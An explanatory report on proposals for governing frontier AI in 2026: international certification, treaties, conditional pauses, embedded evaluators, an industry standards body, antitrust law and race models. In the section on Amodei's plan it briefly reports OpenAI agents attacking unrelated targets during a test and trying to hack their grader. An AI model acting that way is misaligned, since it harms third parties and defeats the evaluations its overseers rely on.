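1. The organisation agrees on minimum standards with governments, companies and outside experts.
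2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The organisation checks the country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. If both are good enough, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified country went into making them. They can also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
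5. After some time, a country must have these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate.

Countries that break international agreements often go unpunished, because punishing them is burdensome and each member would rather another did it. The fifth step addresses this by writing the punishment into every member's law beforehand, so that members would have to act together to avoid applying it.

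Aviation works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether each foreign country supervises its airlines to international standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if the country does not.

The standards could also cover development. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries require licences for any model above a compute threshold (perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP), for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company would describe its training plans to the regulator before it began, and the regulator could check that the company had used the hardware it declared. Data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed project, so a national regulator could prevent a training run.

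Certifying countries also helps protect secrets. An international inspector inside a frontier lab might learn how to build the model and take that knowledge home. Under the 2023 proposal, a national regulator would see the sensitive details, and the international body would mainly judge the regulator. Smaller countries could ask the international body to inspect their companies.

The drawback of this arrangement is that other countries must trust a government to be strict with its own most valuable companies. A regulator can have good laws and enough staff and still go easy on a national champion, and foreign examiners who never see the model would find this hard to detect.

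Trager and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Software is harder to stop at a border than goods are. If one or two large markets left, others could follow. The proposal also excludes military AI, because they expect arms control to take longer. The import rule has probably become harder to apply since they wrote, because companies everywhere now use AI to write software, and it may not be possible to tell from a finished program which model wrote it.

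The trade threat is also weakest against the countries that lead in AI computing power, where it is most needed. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A small country would have little choice but to join the system. If the United States refused to join, however, the other members would have to give up American AI, which would hurt many of them more than it hurt the American labs.

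### The companies' offer to the G7

At the June lunch, the executives asked the G7 for common standards. Hassabis suggested a US-led body in close cooperation with other democracies, and Amodei urged governments not to "splinter". According to an OpenAI official quoted by Semafor, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. G20 leaders created that board after the 2008 crisis to coordinate financial regulators, but it has no legal power over them. Lehane, speaking for one of the companies that had proposed the idea, said that countries and companies were "coalescing" around it.

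Common standards would suit the companies because they could sell one product everywhere. Tom Wheeler, whose Brookings commentary favours accepting the offer, calls it "obviously self-serving" but still useful. He cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Its standards have force because financial markets shun the countries on its blacklist. He also cites the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, which national regulators enforce.

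Either precedent could give AI standards legal force without a new treaty. But Wheeler focuses mostly on problems other than dangerous models, and his standards would cover competition, access to computing power and audits of how companies treat the businesses that depend on them. Governments could use the same approach for frontier safety only if they also agreed on what makes a model dangerous and gave a regulator the power to act.

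### A forum for every country

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and the computer scientist Wendy Hall note that Altman's article never mentioned the UN. They call his forum better than leaving each country to improvise, but object to letting AI companies set the terms. They wrote as the UN was opening its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July, in which all 193 member states could take part.

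The dialogue has no power over AI labs. According to Brookings, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put building up countries' own AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs of the scientific panel, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate yet to meet after that.

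Chesterman and Hall go further and propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would collect evidence, support common standards for tests and incident reports, help governments to regulate, and provide a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. A coalition of willing countries could start it. But the agency would not license every model, so the power to stop a lab would stay with national governments, most of which could only keep a foreign model out of their own market.

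At the UN General Assembly in September, many governments worried as much about being excluded from AI as about its dangers. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported pacing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea's president proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits, and Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. Altman's plan raises the same concerns, because if a forum rewards countries with technology for following its rules, Pakistan might see it as gatekeeping even if the United States sees it as a safety measure.

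### A treaty to cap training

A treaty could also limit training directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would track AI chips, verify how their owners use them, and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using safe existing AI applications.

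MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training above the compute threshold at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 30 times the compute allowed, so the treaty would halt the training of new models on the scale of today's frontier.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty. Development above a compute threshold could continue under audits, but a network of government safety institutes could pause it if the risk became unacceptable.

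A fixed cap has the advantage that inspectors would only have to measure computing power. Under the conditional treaty, they would also have to judge how dangerous a model was, and existing tests are not good at this. But members would have to keep lowering the cap as training methods improved. The cap also depends on finding every large collection of chips, and it is unclear whether this is technically possible. OpenAI's founders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

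| Design | Who could stop a lab | Who would inspect | What members take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | The US government; the forum could only withhold technology | Independent experts, with no access rights settled | That Washington will share the technology fairly |
| Certification of countries | The lab's home government | A national regulator, with an international body checking the regulator | That governments are strict with their own labs |
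| G7 standards | National regulators, once the standards are law | National regulators | That each member enforces the common rules |
| Chesterman and Hall's agency | National governments | National institutes, with help from the agency | That labs and governments share what they know |
| MIRI's treaty | Every government that signs, within its own territory | Treaty inspectors, who would track chips | That nobody has a large hidden supply of chips |

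### Offers to slow down if others do

On 4 June 2026, before Altman's article, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. If a reliable verification system existed, they wrote, "we [Anthropic] expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

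Anthropic's offer is weaker than a promise, because the word "expect" leaves the company free to decide later. The offer also applies only once a verification system exists, and a refusal by any one lab near the frontier would release Anthropic from it. Favaro and Clark acknowledge what is missing: labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

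Favaro and Clark also distinguish between detecting a violation and verifying compliance, which is harder. A satellite image might reveal a new data centre, but a rival would need much more information to confirm that nobody was training a frontier model inside it. They think even detection would be much harder than with other weapons technologies. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a lab that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

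Anthropic's motives drew suspicion because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier the same week, as Quartz reported. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, also points to the timing. A company that wants investors has an obvious reason to prefer an offer that requires nothing of it until its rivals act, though the listing does not show that the offer was insincere.

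In a related statement on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", staff of several labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The first 1,134 signatures came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

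The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement is good evidence that people in rival labs see the same danger, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular slowdown, because they did not have to agree on how slow, for how long or on whose orders. That vagueness may have helped so many rivals to sign. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

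On 21 September, the leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures, warning that AI development could outpace people's ability to control it (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Stanciuc (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission, and says they want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not join (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

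These governments could, without permission from either power, make testing a condition of selling in their own markets. That would constrain how any lab that wants European customers releases its models, but not how it uses them internally.

### The objection that China would not stop

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection to such proposals. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

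This is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, because the danger from Chinese models would remain and Chinese labs would have time to catch up. Favaro and Clark accept this point, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely helped the least cautious developers.

The argument is much weaker against a conditional pause, because American labs would stop only if Chinese labs did too. Bessent would have to show that China would refuse the deal or could cheat undetected. Cheating is the more serious worry, since nobody has built the verification system that Anthropic's offer requires. Washington could test whether China would refuse by offering the deal, and American labs could keep training until inspectors confirmed that Chinese labs had stopped.

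The size of the American lead also matters. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and the UN panel's figures on computing power also suggest a large lead. A country that is far ahead can give up some of its lead for the sake of safety. But computing power is only a rough measure of that lead, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July, and a pause would shrink the lead if only the United States observed it.

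Chesterman and Hall reject the focus on China. They see the main conflict as one between public authority and private power, since every government is struggling with technology that private companies develop under little public oversight. This fairly describes why governments need new institutions, but it does not answer Bessent, because a government with full control over its own labs would still worry about a rival's.

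### What China and the United States have offered

China has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai, according to Brookings. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. A Chinese state research academy also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models.

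These proposals show that China wants a part in writing the rules, but not that it would accept limits on training or let foreign inspectors into its data centres. An organisation for cooperation on innovation could spread safety standards, but it could equally help its members build more capable models.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered one military use of AI and set no limits on the models a lab could train.

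The Trump administration has been cooler towards international rules. It sent a working-level official to the Geneva dialogue, and on 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The US-led coalition Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Neither Pax Silica nor China's new organisation is tasked with stopping a lab.

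## Proposals for the industry to police itself

No treaty or American federal law lets anyone outside a frontier lab slow its work. In September 2026 the labs offered to take on some of this oversight themselves by letting outside evaluators into their offices and founding their own standards body.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly. Under this pacing, companies would keep training new models rather than pause, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

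He thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give safety researchers far more to study, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

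The break-in at Hugging Face also changed Amodei's mind. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei says Anthropic has had less severe incidents of this kind. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal worry, and it assumes that models will become more capable without becoming better behaved.

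His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess whether its models and training methods produce the behaviour the lab intends.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
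3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. In November Amodei added that the United States should keep its export controls on China while it negotiates.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei wants governments to require the other labs to match it.

Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call within two days. 李 reported that Altman again asked for shared industry safety standards and named two outcomes that must be avoided: losing control of AI and letting someone monopolise it. The risk of monopoly is also a reason to be wary of rules that a few large labs write together.

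OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had started talking before Amodei's essay appeared, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Elon Musk's xAI is not one of the three founders, though Musk called Hassabis's plan thoughtful in July and xAI signed the White House Accord at the end of September.

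### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators would see a lab's evidence before the company selects what to publish.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the large consulting firm Accenture, six days after the essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They will also test the models and their safeguards.

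On 15 October a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, began receiving similar access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

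METR published its first results on 5 November. It had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the development that worries Amodei most. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

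Anthropic's redactions seriously limit what the public learns. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert would need to see it to check METR's judgement. But there is also a good reason to redact it if publishing a lab's research methods would speed up the race that the evaluators are there to help slow. A government agency or a second team of evaluators could read the full version without that risk.

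The arrangement did produce a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The published review gave readers a second opinion on Anthropic's own report, but METR could not make Anthropic act on it.

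Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's criteria require that an evaluator hold no shares in the company it examines and not depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in finding that AI is safe to adopt.

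In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

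METR contradicted Anthropic in November, which is some evidence against the worry about friendships. It is not evidence against Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks have no such power over their supervisors.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three labs' planned standards body, SAFA, would set common rules for work that each company now does in its own way. 李, summarising reporting by The Information, lists four functions:

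- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how labs report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

Accreditation might be the most useful of these. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. If SAFA set such standards and every lab accepted them, a company could no longer choose an evaluator that asked for less.

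The founders had not decided who would belong to SAFA. Its standards might later cover Meta and the open-source developers left out of the first round, if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, and that open-source developers would have little say in the standards.

The working group had also not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The US government's testing unit, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want SAFA to add more. Others could reasonably worry that SAFA would duplicate CAISI's work, and the group had not agreed on how to divide it.

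CAISI's condition makes the doubts understandable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. A private body could keep testing through a change of director or president, but having one could also make it easier for the government to leave CAISI weak.

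Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers "have not been set out". A private body could publicly report that a lab had broken its rules, which would embarrass the lab and might worry its customers. It could also expel the lab, but the lab would then no longer be bound by the rules. Its strongest power would be over auditors, who would need its accreditation to find work.

The same companies already have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023 to work on safety and shared standards, and Amazon and Meta joined later. SAFA's planners want a more forceful body that could take a direct part in testing. But one person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern without solving the problem. The Forum's existence gives that warning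 some weight, because there would be less need for a new body if the Forum had real power over its members.

The working group had also begun to discuss possible leaders. According to 李, the names included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but they would be advising a body that accredits METR and sets standards for OpenAI. Because the field has so few specialists, SAFA would need strict rules about who may take part in which decision.

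The labs do not appear to have launched SAFA by early December.

### How the plan lost federal oversight

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body overseen by the government. In July the Council on Foreign Relations thought the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. The White House even drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator.

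Reports give two explanations for why the draft order stalled. 李 connects the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both may be true, since officials who already disliked the order could point to opposition from two of the country's most powerful executives. Each executive also had a commercial reason to object. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use for training, so slower training could mean fewer sales. Meta has published the weights of many of its models and cannot take them back, which makes a regulator that can block releases a particular threat to it.

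The White House left the three labs to agree on standards among themselves. With midterm elections due in November, neither Congress nor the administration was in a hurry. When Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

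The pact refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", according to Basu. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, by then an AI adviser to Trump, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Testing the case for self-regulation

The argument for letting the industry police itself has four premises. The labs know more about their models than anyone else does. They can act faster than a legislature. A disaster would hurt them too, so they share an interest in preventing one. And the government is not acting, so the alternative to self-regulation is no regulation.

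It's hard to dispute that the labs know the most about frontier AI. Even METR, which has evaluated frontier models for years, needed desks inside Anthropic to study how quickly the company's research was accelerating. But a company can fail to act on what it knows. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders can also learn much of what the labs know once they have access. The labs' expertise is therefore a good reason to make them share information, but a weaker reason to let them decide what to do about it.

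A single lab can act fast. METR published its first assessment less than eight weeks after Amodei promised embedded evaluators, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Joint action by the labs has been much slower. Nearly twelve weeks after OpenAI confirmed the plan for a standards body, the founders had published no membership rules, tests or penalties. Rival labs have to negotiate with each other, as legislators do, and any of them can withdraw.

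The labs also have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, since a serious accident at one company would probably bring lawsuits and strict new laws for all of them. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Such a company would lose a great deal in a disaster, but most of the victims would be outsiders, while its shareholders would receive the profits from moving quickly. Its interest in safety is therefore likely to be smaller than the public's.

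The premise that government is not acting is the weakest, because it is only partly true and the industry helped to cause the inaction. Two chief executives publicly opposed the White House draft. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, helped fund Leading the Future, a political campaign group that started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By October the group had reported a quarter without new donations, and groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

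The federal government also took some steps in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. The group commissioned a report on the risks from AI in cybersecurity, biology and loss of control, and asked an official to set up ways of reporting incidents. Neither task gives anyone the power to stop a lab. But SAFA also plans to handle incident reporting, so the labs may soon have a public alternative to their own system.

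Even if all four premises were true, they would support self-regulation only until a government was ready to act. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. When Hassabis proposed a voluntary start in July, Yoshua Bengio asked for a clear path to mandatory rules, which SAFA lacks. SAFA was supposed to have an agency above it, but its founders went ahead without one.

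### When a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law

If the companies have accepted responsibility for safety, as Sacks says, one could reply to Amodei that each of them can slow down without new rules. Anthropic and OpenAI are each free to delay a model for as long as they like. They have less legal freedom to agree to slow down together, which is the only kind of slowdown that wouldn't put a careful lab behind its competitors.

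Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as automatically illegal, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A plan to pace AI development could contain agreements of both kinds.

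| Agreement between labs | Effect on competition | Probable legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods for testing models | Each lab still decides what to build and when to sell it | Low |
| Shared reports of safety incidents | Rivals may learn about each other's unreleased products | Low, if the reports leave out business plans |
| A promise not to release models that fail a common test | Some products reach customers late or never | Moderate |
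| A joint limit on training or on the speed of progress | Every lab offers customers less than it could | High |

The last two could still violate antitrust law even if the motive were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Labs that called their product too dangerous for normal competition would be making a similar argument.

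Agreements to slow innovation can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. A court might have more sympathy for AI labs, because they would be holding back something dangerous rather than something that protected the public. But customers could still complain that competing labs had agreed to withhold better products.

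The White House's encouragement offers little protection. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, the Supreme Court held that federal officials' knowledge or approval of the scheme gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. An administration that asked for an agreement would be unlikely to prosecute the companies for it, but a later one might, and customers could sue for three times their losses in the meantime.

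The government support that Amodei asks for could take several forms. The Justice Department could state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Companies that carry out a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act have a legal defence, but a lasting exemption for AI would have to come from Congress.

A 2004 law that protects standards bodies might help SAFA somewhat. Courts must judge such a body's standard-setting under the rule of reason, and the body can avoid triple damages if it notifies the authorities. This protection does not cover the companies that take part. To qualify, a body needs an open process, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A group of three labs that wrote benchmarks for everyone else would have difficulty meeting those conditions, so SAFA's undecided membership matters legally as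 well as politically.

Any antitrust exemption would need to be narrow. Amodei wants pacing to leave the labs' commercial advantage intact, but antitrust law exists to stop companies from privately arranging to protect such an advantage. Labs allowed to discuss the speed of research could easily start discussing prices or how to keep newcomers out. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the permitted subjects, requiring a government official to attend the discussions and setting an end date for the exemption.

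A legal limit on the speed of development would avoid the antitrust problem, because a lab that obeys a law has not conspired with anyone. In November Amodei outlined legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Rivals may lawfully lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to government from antitrust claims. The three labs could therefore ask Congress to impose a limit, even though they would risk prosecution if they agreed on one themselves.

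## What game theory and economics predict

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why a company might ask Congress to slow it down, even though this seems to be against its own interest. It also offers a way to work out how large a penalty and how good an inspection would be needed to make a lab keep its commitments.

### A race with one winner

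*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses its level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

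Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n with n equal teams. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

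Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Risk in this race usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about where they stand. Two teams that know they are almost level can see that cutting corners could win the race, so both cut their precautions, whereas a team that doesn't know its position can't tell when this would work. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks. The risk is still always lowest when no team knows any team's capability,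 including its own.

Parts of this describe the labs of 2026 well. There are few of them, and they are closely matched. According to Axios, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Each lab can also use published benchmark scores to judge roughly how good its rivals' released models are.

Some of the model's other assumptions also fit frontier AI badly. Labs release new models every few months and several earn money at once, so there is no single finishing line. They can also change their precautions when a rival changes its own. A lab can do harm without winning, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but in the model only the winner can cause a disaster. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such work, finds that most models of AI regulation assume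 a winner-takes-all race, although shared benchmarks and joint testing could favour cooperation.

### When it helps to see what a rival is doing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that information can make a race safer when labs react to each other, which weakens one argument against embedded evaluators. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction, g, of top speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

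The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, a permanent race is not stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not. Between those values, a safe pace and a permanent race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

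Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's internal models stay hidden until release. A firm can race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing continues only if the rival finds out quickly. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay.

The two results are compatible because they concern different information. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by taking risks, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can respond if it is not. An evaluator might therefore do the most good by reporting whether a lab has kept its promises, without publishing exactly how far ahead it is.

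Detecting quickly that a rival has stopped can still backfire. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Their earlier model concerns firms that stop for good and suspect that a rival may never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

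### How much one careful lab can achieve

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Such firms would want a rule that slowed all of them. The model also suggests caution about limiting computing power, because when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can reduce the risk by allowing more safety work.

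A firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago News. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates this effect and finds it weak. In Gan's model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving early but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, labs at full speed go from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

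A common rule that served the three labs' joint interest would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopted that pace, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The risk would then fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no speed limit. Even if the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because labs would race faster once racing was safer. Instead of a speed limit, every lab could publish its research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace. But foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, would get the research too.

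### When skipping a test pays

An example with invented figures shows what a penalty has to do. Two labs have each built a model that needs another month of testing. A lab that releases first takes $400 million of business from the other. If both test or both skip testing, neither gains business from the other.

Each lab is $400 million better off skipping the tests, whatever the other does, because it either takes business from a rival that tests or avoids losing business to one that doesn't. So both skip them, neither earns more than if both had tested, and the public gets two untested models. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective-action problem.

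A penalty changes the choice only if the chance of detection times the size of the penalty exceeds $400 million.

| Penalty | Cost to the lab | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fine | $1 million | None is high enough |
| 5% of $40 billion in annual revenue | $2 billion | More than 20% |
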